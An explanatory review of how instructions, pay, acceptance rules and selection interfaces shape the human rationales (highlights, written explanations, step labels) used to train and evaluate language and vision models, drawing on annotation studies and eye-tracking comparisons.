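# How pay, instructions and interfaces shape the human explanations used to train and evaluate AI models

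## What annotator rationales are and how they supervise models

An annotator rationale is the reason a person gives for a label, answer or judgment while producing data for a machine-learning model. Annotators may be experts, students, the researchers themselves, or crowdworkers, who take paid jobs through online task platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The requester is the researcher or company that designs the task, pays for it and accepts or rejects the work. Requesters use rationales to train or evaluate models. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) surveyed 65 language-processing datasets that include explanations and found that people had supplied the explanations in more than 90% of them.

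### Forms of rationale

A highlight rationale marks the part of the input that supports the label. In a positive film review, an annotator might mark the words "the romance was enchanting" and leave the plot summary unmarked.

A written explanation gives the reason for a label in the annotator's own words and can draw on knowledge that the input does not contain. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected such explanations in *e-SNLI* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, the premise describes an adult in black holding a stick, the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed, and the label is contradiction. The annotator wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

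A worked solution sets out the steps to an answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes a school problem in which Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, converts that to 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6 each. Step labels are a related kind of rationale, in which the annotator marks each step of an existing solution as good, neutral or bad. If a model correctly multiplied 4 by 2 but then divided 8 by 16, the annotator would mark the first step good and the second bad. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, released 800,000 such labels as the dataset PRM800K.

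The boundaries between types of explanation are loose. Wiegreffe and Marasović classify a set of worked algebra solutions as free-text explanations, though they have a separate class, structured explanations, for chains of facts and sentences that follow a prescribed pattern.

### Learning from highlighted words

Work on training with highlights goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. A classifier given only reviews and their labels needs many labelled reviews, which are expensive to produce, to learn which words were responsible for the labels. An annotator who has just read a review already knows which words mattered, so marking them should take little extra time and leave the classifier less to work out. Zaidan and colleagues hypothesised that, in some situations, annotators' time would be better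 spent giving reasons than labelling more reviews.

One of the three researchers highlighted 1,800 film reviews, with between eight and nine phrases in each on average. For every highlighted phrase they made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. They then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that here learns one weight per word, under an additional constraint:

*y* (*w*·*x* − *w*·*v*) ≥ *µ*

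Here *x* is the original review, *v* is the copy without the phrase, *w* is the weights, and *y* is the label (+1 or −1). The classifier must favour the correct label more strongly with the phrase than without it, by a margin *µ*, but training allows violations with a penalty. With 1,600 training reviews, adding highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlights on only half of those reviews raised it to 91.7%.

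The figures also allow a rough test of the hypothesis about time. Eight hundred reviews, half of them with highlights, gave 89.2%, slightly more than 1,600 reviews with labels alone. For three of the four annotators whom Zaidan and colleagues timed, highlighting and labelling together took roughly twice as long as labelling, so the smaller set would take about as long as 1,200 plain labels. The fourth annotator needed four and a half times as long, and at that rate the smaller set would take longer than 1,600 plain labels. In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) later found that it took about 2.5 times as long. The 0.7-point advantage is also small, amounting to between one and two reviews in a test set of 200. The highlights came from a researcher who knew what they were for, so the result is weak evidence about crowdworkers in a hurry.

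### Other uses, and what a human reference can measure

In that experiment the model still outputs only a label, and the highlights act as an extra training signal. Researchers can also train a model to predict the annotator's text word by word, so that it learns to write similar explanations or solutions itself. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model on worked solutions, it solved 20.6% of test problems, compared with 5.2% when they trained it to give the final answer directly. Part of that gap may come from the extra computation that writing out steps allows, regardless of who wrote the training solutions. A process reward model learns to predict step labels, and researchers can then use its scores to rank solutions or as a reward in further training.

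Human rationales are also used to evaluate models' explanations. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets with human highlights into a benchmark that scores a model's highlights partly by their overlap with the human ones. This overlap measures plausibility, which is how closely a model's explanation matches what people give or accept as a reason. It does not measure faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reports what produced the model's output.

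Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should not be used to test faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge might mistake a convincing explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's real reasoning.

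### From the task screen to the model

The requester's instructions set what counts as a reason and how many to mark. Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, and told annotators they need not mark everything. In their 2020 instructions, which Sullivan and colleagues reprint, Sen and colleagues asked for all words and phrases suggesting that the review is positive. The amount of text marked can differ a great deal. The original highlights in ERASER's film reviews cover 7 to 9% of the text, whereas the annotators DeYoung and colleagues hired to mark all the evidence in a subset covered 19%. The wording need not explain the whole difference, because the annotators were also different.

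The requester also decides whether to show annotators the correct label before asking for the reason, and Camburu and colleagues showed it. Annotators who doubt the label they are given still have to defend it, and their explanation may then be, in Wiegreffe and Marasović's words, "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess".

Even the example in the instructions can influence what annotators write. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied SNLI, the dataset on which e-SNLI is built. SNLI's annotators read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A simple classifier given only the new sentence, without the caption, predicted the correct label 67% of the time, against 34% for always guessing the most common label. It relied on annotation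 artifacts, which are patterns that come from how the requester collected the data and not from the task the data should represent. The guidelines' example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were typical of entailed (definitely true) sentences across the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues think the example likely primed the annotators, but they infer this from word counts, since no second group worked from a different example.

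**Interface.** Zaidan's annotators put phrases in bold in an HTML editor. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, which compared instruction wordings in controlled experiments, Chiang and Lee (2022) had annotators enter 0 or 1 for every word. Camburu and colleagues' browser page checked that each explanation had at least three tokens (words or punctuation marks), did not copy either sentence, and reused at least half of the words the annotator had just highlighted.

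**Payment and acceptance.** The requester decides whether to pay by the hour or by the piece, and when to reject work. Chiang and Lee paid USD 0.08 per text and rejected any submission with no words marked. This rule excludes blank submissions but doesn't stop annotators from marking the first word every time, as Chiang and Lee found some did.

Annotators then decide how thorough to be. In the 2007 study, two paid students with the same guidelines and tool averaged 5 and 10 highlights per review. Zaidan and colleagues expected annotators to have limited patience, be sloppy and prefer some kinds of evidence over others, and in *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) built a statistical model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight. In the earlier paper, Zaidan and colleagues had also simulated a "lazy annotator" by deleting highlights at random, and found no notable difference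 from leaving the same share of reviews without highlights. But annotators in a hurry are unlikely to skip phrases at random, and the researchers acknowledged that the simulation could not test whether the most noticeable phrases teach a model more.

Camburu and colleagues searched for explanations that followed stock templates, which made up 11% of the total, and had annotators redo them. Cobbe and colleagues had other workers solve every problem again, then repaired or discarded the problems with conflicting answers. Because they compared only final answers, a solution with a faulty step could pass if it reached the right number.

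When several annotators explain the same item, the requester can keep one rationale, keep them all, or take a majority vote on each word. A vote among three annotators discards any reason that only one of them gave, so the result depends on how much they agree.

The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of words on which they made the same choice and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each mark 12 words of a 100-word review, and 5 of those words are the same. They agree on those 5 words and on the 81 that both skipped, so *p*ₒ is 0.86. *p*ₑ is 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.789, so κ is (0.86 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.34.

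Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators. Sullivan and colleagues found an alpha near 1.0 for the labels of ten film reviews but only about 0.3 for the highlights. DeYoung and colleagues report a much higher kappa, 0.71, for film reviews, but they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks, which raises the figure. Careful annotators can still disagree, since there can be several good reasons for a label. Low agreement can also reflect ambiguity in the text, as when Zaidan's annotators used the phrase "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" to support opposite verdicts.

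Finally, model developers decide how much weight the rationale gets in training. Camburu and colleagues trained one model on a weighted sum, α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss, and chose α = 0.6 because it gave the best label accuracy. Among the examples this model labeled correctly, about 35% of its explanations were correct. A version they trained only to explain, using the same human-written explanations, reached about 50%.

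### What ERASER's datasets disclose

Anyone who uses a dataset depends on its makers to report these choices. Chiang and Lee reviewed the seven datasets in ERASER and listed in an appendix what they could find.

| Dataset and task | Platform | Worker qualifications | Pay | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews (sentiment) | Upwork | 2 fluent English speakers | Reported | Not reported |
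| Evidence Inference (clinical trial results) | Upwork | 4 medical professionals who passed a pre-test | Reported | Not reported |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Mechanical Turk | Approval rate above 98%, over 10,000 approved tasks, five countries | Reported | Not reported |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | Mechanical Turk | Not reported | Not reported | Reported |
| e-SNLI (inference) | Mechanical Turk | Not reported | Not reported | Reported |
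| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | Mechanical Turk | Not reported | Not reported | Reported |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | Unclear | Not reported | Not reported | Reported |

No row gives both the instructions and details of who did the work and for how much. The top three rows describe the extra annotation that DeYoung and colleagues commissioned, not the original collection, though Zaidan and colleagues did print much of their 2007 guidelines. The bottom four are based on the datasets' own papers. Instructions marked "reported" may not be given verbatim, since Wiegreffe and Marasović observe that dataset papers typically paraphrase what annotators read.

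Disclosing pay and task time lets outsiders calculate what annotators earned per hour. For BoolQ, DeYoung and colleagues paid USD 1.50 per document and later found that each document took 21 minutes on average, which comes to about USD 4.30 an hour. They said the low rate was unintended. The four datasets at the bottom of the table don't have enough disclosed information for outsiders to calculate hourly pay.

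### Human and model-written reasons in 2026

Models now write much of the reasoning that other models learn from. According to *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026), the field moved from reasoning templates that users specify to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own reasoning and earns reward for answers that can be verified. Some models are still given the correct answer and asked to explain it, a practice that *Rationale-Grounded In-Context Learning for Time Series Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) traces back to e-SNLI's human annotators. Models also label reasoning steps in some projects. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model graded the steps of a system that searches documents to answer questions, and the researchers checked 50 of the step sequences by hand and agreed with 84% of the labels. Projects still use people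 when they need a reference or an expert's check. *MUSE* (2026) trains models on rationales that a language model extracted from scientific papers, but uses human rationales to score the extraction. For the benchmark *ToolComp* (2025), annotators marked each step of a tool-using model correct or incorrect and rewrote the incorrect ones. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) favours verbatim spans over free prose because they make the reasoning auditable. Model-written data, like human-written data, can contain artifacts that give away the label. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers could predict the labels in model-written data without seeing the premise.

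## Highlighting words: how task wording and the selection tool change what is marked

Requesters who want highlights must decide how to word the request and how annotators will select the words. Sullivan and colleagues tested both decisions in controlled experiments with 332 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited through the crowdsourcing service Prolific. Every participant labelled the same ten film reviews, 2,254 words in all, as positive or negative. After labelling each review, they moved to a second screen and marked the words that supported their label. Two of the reviews were short, two were long, four were strongly for or against the film, and two mostly described the film without justifying a verdict.

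The study had three phases, each with different participants. In the first, groups received different wordings of the task. In the second, some groups also marked evidence for the label they had rejected. In the third, the researchers changed the selection tool. They analysed data from 18 people in each group.

### Six ways of asking

In the neutral version, participants were asked to mark the most important words and phrases suggesting that the review was positive (or negative). Another version added that they should mark only words that would suggest the same sentiment in other reviews. Two versions set a target of 10 to 20% of the words, and one of these showed the current percentage on screen. Of the remaining two, one reused Zaidan's request for the most important words and the other reused Sen's request for all supporting words.

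The median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on how the task was worded, and the differences were not statistically significant. The groups also marked largely the same words. Sullivan and colleagues counted how many of the 18 people in each group had marked each word, and the correlations between the groups' counts ranged from 0.91 to 0.95.

People within a group differed far more. Among those who read Zaidan's wording, a quarter marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%. Because of this spread, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences between wordings. With 18 people per group and standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points, two wordings would have had to differ by roughly four to six points to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An increase from 10% to 13% could easily have been missed.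 The percentage target was also a weak test because people typically marked about 12% anyway, which is within the target range.

The comparison between "all" and "most important" is more informative. In ERASER's film reviews, annotators who had to mark all the evidence marked at least ten percentage points more of the text than the original annotators did. If the word "all" had caused that gap, Sullivan's experiment should have detected one of that size, but it didn't. The difference in ERASER is therefore probably due more to the annotators or to other parts of their instructions.

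Task wording did affect how often participants marked some phrases. One reviewer avoids spoilers and ends with indirect praise, promising readers that "you'll be glad I didn't say too much". Of the 18 participants who had to choose evidence that would carry over to other reviews, 11 marked "you'll be glad", compared with at most five in the neutral, Zaidan and Sen groups.

### Removing the ability to drag

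In the first two phases, participants could click on single words or drag across several at once. For the third, Sullivan and colleagues kept Zaidan's wording but removed dragging for two groups, who could still mark every word they wanted, one click at a time. The median share of words marked fell from 14.2% with dragging to 5.7% without it. In the other click-only group, whose instructions said "words" instead of "words and phrases", the median was 4.5%.

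One reviewer calls a film the "worst movie I have seen". All 18 people in each group marked "worst", and nine of those who could drag marked the whole phrase. Without dragging, eight people marked at least "worst movie", but only three of them marked the whole phrase. In the group that read "words", three marked at least "worst movie" and one marked the whole phrase. The same reviewer ends by saying that the film would be worth watching only if every other film on earth, and television too, had been destroyed. Most participants without dragging marked only the last word, "destroyed", which on its own could describe the plot of a disaster film rather than the reviewer's opinion.

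The mix of marked words also differed. With dragging, 26.9% of the marked words were nouns, 17.8% were verbs and 17.1% were adjectives. In the click-only group that read "words", 37.4% were adjectives. This group marked fewer of the adjectives in the reviews than people who could drag (22.0% compared with 31.3%), but it marked very few other words. It marked between 0.6% and 6.7% of the words in each other part of speech, compared with 10.3% to 25.1% with dragging. Sullivan and colleagues caution that adjectives carry much of the sentiment in a review, so the shift may look different in other tasks.

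### Selection effort as a cost

A plausible explanation is that dragging makes phrases easier to mark. A participant who can drag marks all five words of "worst movie I have seen" at once. Without dragging, the phrase takes five clicks, and the first already marks "worst", the word that expresses the verdict. Over the ten reviews, the median shares correspond to about 320 marked words with dragging and about 130 without it. Participants who couldn't drag would have needed about 190 more clicks to mark as many words, for no extra pay.

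This is an interpretation, because Sullivan and colleagues did not vary effort separately from the tool. They had expected that clicking every word might make people more intentional and careful, which would also lead them to mark fewer filler words. But the click-only participants finished significantly faster than those who could drag, and when both groups read "words and phrases", clicking did not produce noticeably higher agreement. Neither result rules out greater care, since people with fewer words to mark would finish sooner anyway, but effort explains both results more easily.

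Dragging can also mark words that the participant doesn't consider evidence. A sweep from "worst" to "seen" includes "I" and "have", whereas clicking leaves those words unmarked unless someone chooses them. Some of the 14.2% may therefore be words that participants included because leaving them out would have taken extra gestures. Dragging can mark too many words and clicking too few, and the experiment cannot show which set of highlights is closer to what people regarded as their reasons. An interface in which two clicks mark the start and end of a phrase would help separate the effect of clicking effort from the effect of any hint that dragging gives about how much text to mark at a time.

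### Agreement, and how to combine highlights

Participants agreed much less on the highlights than on the labels. Krippendorff's alpha for the labels was at least 0.8, even on the long and ambiguous reviews. For the highlights, it averaged between 0.28 and 0.35 in the groups that could drag, and was highest for the short reviews. Without dragging, it was 0.29, or 0.38 when the instructions also asked for "words". Sullivan and colleagues suggest that requesters who want consistent highlights may do best without dragging, but their figures support this only when the instructions also ask for "words". They also warn that maximising consistency may exclude diverse opinions.

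Not every highlighting task produces near-perfect agreement on labels. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two hate-speech datasets. For English social-media posts with three annotators each, alpha is 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlights, so people agree slightly more on which words to highlight than on the label. For Portuguese comments about politicians, which two experts annotated, alpha is 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the highlights.

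How a requester combines these highlights can enlarge or hide the effect of the tool. Muscato and colleagues compare a majority vote on each word with a union, which keeps any word that someone marked, and with a soft version, which gives each word a graded weight across annotators. In Sullivan's data, a majority vote on "worst movie I have seen" would keep only "worst" in the two click-only groups. With dragging, exactly half of the participants marked the whole phrase, which is right at the threshold for a majority. The soft version would preserve this difference between the tools, but a union would remove it by keeping all five words in all three groups, because at least one person in each group marked them.

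Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer versions generally work better for training and evaluation, though their results vary by dataset. One of their scores measures how well a model ranks human-marked words above the rest. With one training method, switching from majority to soft labels and highlights raised this score from 0.753 to 0.798 on the English posts but lowered it from 0.831 to 0.814 on the Portuguese ones.

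### Evidence for the label not chosen

Ordinary highlights mark only the evidence for the label a person chose. In the second phase, Sullivan and colleagues had three groups mark evidence for their chosen label and then for the opposite label. The median participant marked 10.3% to 12.9% of the words as evidence for the chosen label and a further 3.5% to 4.8% as evidence against it. Participants agreed less on the opposing evidence, with an alpha between 0.19 and 0.26.

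Some of this evidence was weak. The reviewer who hated the film warns fans of the actor Michael Madsen not to be drawn in, but seven of 18 people in the neutral group marked "Madsen fans" as a reason to think the review was positive, as did seven in the group given Zaidan's wording. Only two did so in the group told to mark words that would suggest the same sentiment elsewhere, which is another case where that instruction changed how many people marked a particular phrase.

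Participants also marked the same words as evidence for both sides. At least once, 77.8% of people given the Zaidan wording and 72.2% of those given the "other reviews" wording did this. For example, they marked "not very interesting" as negative evidence and "interesting" as positive evidence, or marked praise for avoiding "the usual happy ending" as positive and "happy ending" as negative. A classifier that learns one weight per word, like the one Zaidan and colleagues trained in 2007, cannot represent both uses. Ordinary one-sided highlights are also ambiguous, because an unmarked word may be irrelevant or may support the other side.

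### Seven instruction sets on Mechanical Turk

Chiang and Lee appear to reach the opposite conclusion about instructions. They chose 100 items with clear, correct labels from each of two datasets, SST-2 and CoS-E, and had three Mechanical Turk workers annotate every item under each of seven sets of instructions. They gave workers the answer to each item. SST-2 contains short film-review texts labeled positive or negative. CoS-E contains commonsense questions with five possible answers, and workers marked words in the question. For example, one question is about someone falling asleep at school, and the answer is boredom.

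Before comparing instructions, Chiang and Lee compared workers. A requester on Mechanical Turk can restrict a task to people with a minimum approval rate, the percentage of a worker's past submissions that requesters accepted. Chiang and Lee expected each item to take about 40 seconds. On CoS-E the average time rose from 22 seconds among workers with approval rates above 80% to 52 seconds among those above 95%. On SST-2 the group above 80% had the longest average, 71 seconds, but many of its members still hurried. About a third took less than 30 seconds, and roughly another third took more than 90, which raised the average.

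Empty submissions show the difference between groups more clearly, since workers were told that Chiang and Lee would reject them. About 17% of CoS-E submissions from workers with approval rates above 80% had no words marked. Only about 1.7% of workers with rates above 95% submitted an empty annotation. But in every group, some workers missed obviously important words or marked mostly punctuation and stop words (common words such as "the" and "is"). Even some workers with Amazon's "Master" qualification consistently did poor work.

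Chiang and Lee therefore selected the workers for the instruction comparison themselves. Candidates needed an approval rate above 95% and more than 5,000 approved tasks, and the researchers read their work on ten trial items. They tried not to favour any one style of marking, but the results still come from a screened group, not from Mechanical Turk workers in general.

| Instruction | SST-2: words marked | SST-2: stop words among them | CoS-E: words marked | CoS-E: stop words among them |
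|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the answer | 36% | 21% | 32% | 17% |
| Words critical for predicting the answer | 29% | 17% | 43% | 24% |
| Parts that support the answer | 32% | 24% | 30% | 17% |
| Parts critical for predicting the answer | 38% | 27% | 36% | 19% |
| Parts that support, plus examples with few words marked | 36% | 24% | 33% | 16% |
| Parts that support, plus examples with long spans marked | 45% | 28% | 38% | 24% |
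| Words whose removal would lower your confidence in the answer | 21% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

The first four instructions mean nearly the same thing, and the differences in their results follow no pattern. On SST-2, replacing "support" with "critical" reduced the share when annotators were asked for words and increased it when they were asked for parts. On CoS-E, it increased the share in both cases. Asking for "parts" did not reliably produce longer highlights, although Chiang and Lee had expected it to.

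Each set of worked examples contained four annotated items. Workers who saw long spans marked nine percentage points more on SST-2 and five more on CoS-E than workers who saw minimal ones. Chiang and Lee take this as evidence that examples can guide annotators. But the amount marked also varied across the near-synonyms, which should have made no difference, by nine points on SST-2 and 13 on CoS-E. Workers who saw the minimal examples, which were meant to shorten highlights, even marked slightly more than workers with the same instruction and no examples. The long-span examples may have led workers to mark more, as intended, but the evidence is modest.

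The removal test has stronger support. Annotators consider whether they would be less sure of the answer without each word, which is more specific than judging whether the word is important. Workers who applied this test marked the fewest words on both datasets, and only a tenth of those were stop words. On SST-2 they also agreed with one another more than workers under any other instruction, while examples did not improve agreement. These differences in agreement mostly disappeared on CoS-E, where kappa was generally higher. Chiang and Lee suggest that short commonsense questions leave less room for disagreement than opinions about what makes a film good.

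### When instructions make a difference

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, swapping one phrase in the instructions for a similar one had no consistent effect on how much people marked. The clearest effect came from the removal test, which Sullivan and colleagues did not try. That test changes the decision an annotator makes about each word.

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, found a similarly large effect when they changed the question. Annotators on Prolific read 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations. In one version they marked the words that showed why the person was, say, a surgeon, and in the other, why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. The average highlight fell from eight words to four. In one surgeon's biography, annotators marked "medical degree" only in the first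 version, presumably because a physician would have one too. Only the "rather than" annotators went through a selection phase with clear guidelines, so the difference may not be due to the wording alone. Agreement between the two versions was about as high as agreement within each, so the shorter highlights seem to have drawn on much the same words.

The number of annotators also affects how different two sets of instructions look. When Sullivan and colleagues used three random people from each group instead of all 18, the correlations between wordings dropped from above 0.9 to between 0.56 and 0.65. The drop came from words that only some people in any group mark. Chiang and Lee had three annotators per item and compared them in pairs, so some of the poor agreement they found between instructions probably reflects differences between individuals.

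People also marked much more of the text in Chiang and Lee's study (20 to 45%) than in Sullivan and colleagues' (roughly 5 to 14%). Text length explains part of this difference. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) uses a subset of SST-2 whose sentences average 18 tokens, so a single marked word is more than 5% of an average sentence. Sullivan's reviews average 225 words, so one word is less than half a percent. The two studies also calculated the share differently, as Chiang and Lee averaged it across texts, while Sullivan and colleagues pooled all ten reviews, which gave the long ones more weight.

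The selection tools may also have contributed. Chiang and Lee's workers had to enter a 0 or a 1 for every word, so marking a word took no more effort than rejecting it. In Sullivan's interface, leaving a word unmarked took no effort.

Survey researchers have tested a similar contrast. In *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) gave university students lists of items, such as descriptions of their campus. Some students ticked every item that applied, and others answered yes or no to each one. Across 16 comparisons, students chose an average of 4.1 items when ticking boxes and 5.0 when answering yes or no. The yes-or-no format took about two and a half times as long on average. Among students who ticked boxes, those who took longer than average chose 5.6 items and the rest chose 3.7. The faster students also favoured items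 near the top of the list. Smyth and colleagues infer that ticking boxes encourages people to stop once they have given a reasonable answer.

They also checked whether people who answered every item were saying yes just to be agreeable. Adding a "neutral" or "don't know" option did not draw answers away from "yes", which makes that explanation less likely. Forced-choice questions also gave more accurate data in Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’*. The survey effect, an increase of about a fifth, is much too small to explain the whole gap between the highlighting studies. Neither highlighting study tested both entering 0 or 1 and clicking on the same texts.

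### How the instructions moved explanation-method scores

Chiang and Lee then used the SST-2 highlights to evaluate five methods that explain a model's output by giving each word an importance score. Gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's internal representation, and Smooth Gradient averages that measure over noisy copies of that representation. Integrated Gradient adds up the responses along a path from an empty input to the real one. Occlusion masks a word and records how far the score for the correct label falls. LIME removes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the results.

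The researchers applied all five methods to a version of the language model BERT that they had trained on SST-2. For each text, they selected each method's highest-scoring words, matching the average number marked by the three annotators, and calculated Cohen's kappa with each annotator. They kept the highest of the three values for each text and averaged these across the texts.

| Method | Removal test | Long-span examples | Range across all seven instructions |
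|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39–0.42 |
| Smooth Gradient | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Integrated Gradient | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.34–0.47 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.26–0.34 |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 |

Integrated Gradient ranks first with highlights from the removal test and third with highlights from the long-span examples, although the model and the explanations are the same in every column. Across the seven instructions, it ranks first twice and third five times. A researcher with only one of these sets of highlights could not tell that the ranking depended on which set was used.

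Chiang and Lee expected Occlusion to do best with the removal test, because both involve taking a word away. Its score there was its highest, 0.34, but it scored the same with the instruction to mark supporting parts. The amount of text marked may matter more than how closely the method resembles the instruction. Integrated Gradient's score falls almost steadily as the share of words marked rises, from 0.47 at 21% to 0.34 at 45%, and Occlusion's shows a similar pattern. The method may select only as many words as annotators marked on average, so short highlights test its top few choices, while long ones also test lower-ranked choices. Gradient's score stays nearly level, so the calculation does not always produce this decline.

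These scores come without margins of error, and differences of one or two hundredths over 100 short texts mean little. Using the closest of three annotators also raises every score. The results on CoS-E were unlike those on SST-2. The model answered only 48.5% of the CoS-E questions correctly, so Chiang and Lee think the methods may have had little sensible behaviour to explain.

### Unblurring an image with or without the answer

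None of the experiments above varied whether annotators saw the correct answer. Sullivan's participants justified labels they had chosen, while Chiang and Lee supplied the label. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) describes supplying the label as the usual practice in highlight datasets. In that paper's dataset, annotators chose the label themselves and could call a sentence neutral, so that nobody had to justify a sentiment they did not see.

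Brandl and Eberle used highlights of both kinds to score language models' explanations, and mostly found moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6) with each of the English sets. This does not show that supplying the label is harmless, because the sets also differed in other ways. Crowdworkers produced one set and two annotators with linguistic training produced the other, and Brandl and Eberle kept only crowdworker highlights whose labels were correct.

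*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) provides a more direct comparison, for images. Mechanical Turk workers saw a blurred picture and a question about it. They rubbed the mouse over the regions they considered useful, and the more they rubbed a region, the sharper it became. The sharpened regions form a highlight rationale for the answer.

Das and colleagues tried three interfaces. In the first, workers saw only the blurred image and the question, and typed their answer. In the second, they also saw the correct answer, and had to sharpen as few regions as possible while still allowing someone else to answer. The third also showed them the unblurred image. The researchers then showed the partly sharpened images to new people and recorded how often they answered correctly.

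| What the annotator saw | Accuracy of new people using the sharpened picture |
|---|---|
| Blurred image | 75.2% |
| Blurred image and answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred image, answer and original image | 71.2% |
| New people saw the original image instead | 80.0% |

Workers who were not given the answer did not know when to stop sharpening the picture. When asked how many players were in it, a worker might sharpen an area with two of them, answer "two" and never find the third. Workers who knew the answer was three kept looking. Most of these errors involved counting or yes-or-no questions.

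Workers who saw the original image had the most information but produced the least useful pictures. Das and colleagues describe the task as counterintuitive because these workers had to imagine someone who could not see the original. People who already know where everything is may underestimate how much another viewer needs to see. Annotators who highlight text after reading all of it could have the same difficulty, though the image experiment did not test that.

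The 3.5-point gain from showing the answer can't be attributed to the answer alone, because the instructions changed at the same time. Das and colleagues give no margin of error for these pilot results. Workers can also raise accuracy by sharpening more of the picture than necessary, and one who sharpened all of it would get close to the 80.0% that people reached with the original. Das and colleagues acknowledge that any region containing a sufficient region is itself sufficient, and they doubt that a smallest necessary region can be defined in pixels. They rely on workers to keep the regions small to save effort, noting that Mechanical Turk's payment structure encourages workers to finish quickly. They chose the interface that showed the answer and used it to build VQA-HAT, a dataset covering almost 60,000 question-image pairs.

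### Highlights compared with eye movements

Eye-tracking can avoid selection effort, since people look at the material anyway while doing the task. In *VQA-MHUG*, Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021) recorded the eye movements of 49 people answering questions about images and compared them with maps from other datasets. Maps from different participants had an average rank correlation of 0.769 with each other. The VQA-MHUG maps had a correlation of 0.710 with those from another eye-tracking dataset, but only 0.612 with those in VQA-HAT, which people made by unblurring parts of the image. Sood and colleagues observe that maps made with a mouse seem to overestimate the relevant area.

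Noise in the unblurring maps may explain part of the lower figure. Das and colleagues found a correlation of 0.623 between different people's maps of the same image and question, so the maps matched eye movements about as well as they matched one another, although the two figures come from different sets of images. But some differences between mouse-tracking and eye-tracking are systematic. In *Saliency Revisited* (2017), eye-tracking recorded more attention to faces and text, while mouse-tracking recorded more attention to motion and to objects associated with touch, taste or smell.

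Highlights match eye movements less closely for text. Eberle and colleagues compared highlights on film-review sentences with laboratory recordings of other people reading the same sentences. They took the words readers had looked at longest, choosing as many as the annotators had highlighted, and found a kappa of 0.31, well above chance. But reading time also reflects how hard a word is to process, whether or not it supports the verdict. Eberle and colleagues add that highlights justify a decision after the fact and should not be confused with the reasoning that led to it, so a highlight isn't wrong just because it disagrees with eye movements.

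Eye movements also change with the task. In *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), readers who knew the question in advance concentrated much more on the passage that answered it than readers who did not. Researchers collecting gaze data, like requesters writing instructions for highlights, therefore still have to decide what to ask and when.

In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (2024), Brandl, Eberle and colleagues tested whether ordinary webcams could make gaze data cheap enough to replace highlights. Participants searched short texts in English, Spanish or German for the answer to a question. The researchers measured how often participants looked longer at a word in the correct answer than at a word elsewhere in the text. The average was around 60% for English and Spanish and around 70% for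 German, compared with 50% by chance, though only 19 people took part in German. The answers averaged fewer than three words, so the study tests whether gaze can locate a short answer but provides little evidence of how gaze compares with the longer, looser highlights that people give for a film review.

Gaze worked better for comparing explanation methods. For each of 12 combinations of model and language, Brandl and colleagues ranked five methods twice, by how well they matched the answer words and by how well they matched the readers' gaze. The two rankings correlated significantly in nine of the 12 combinations, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.97.

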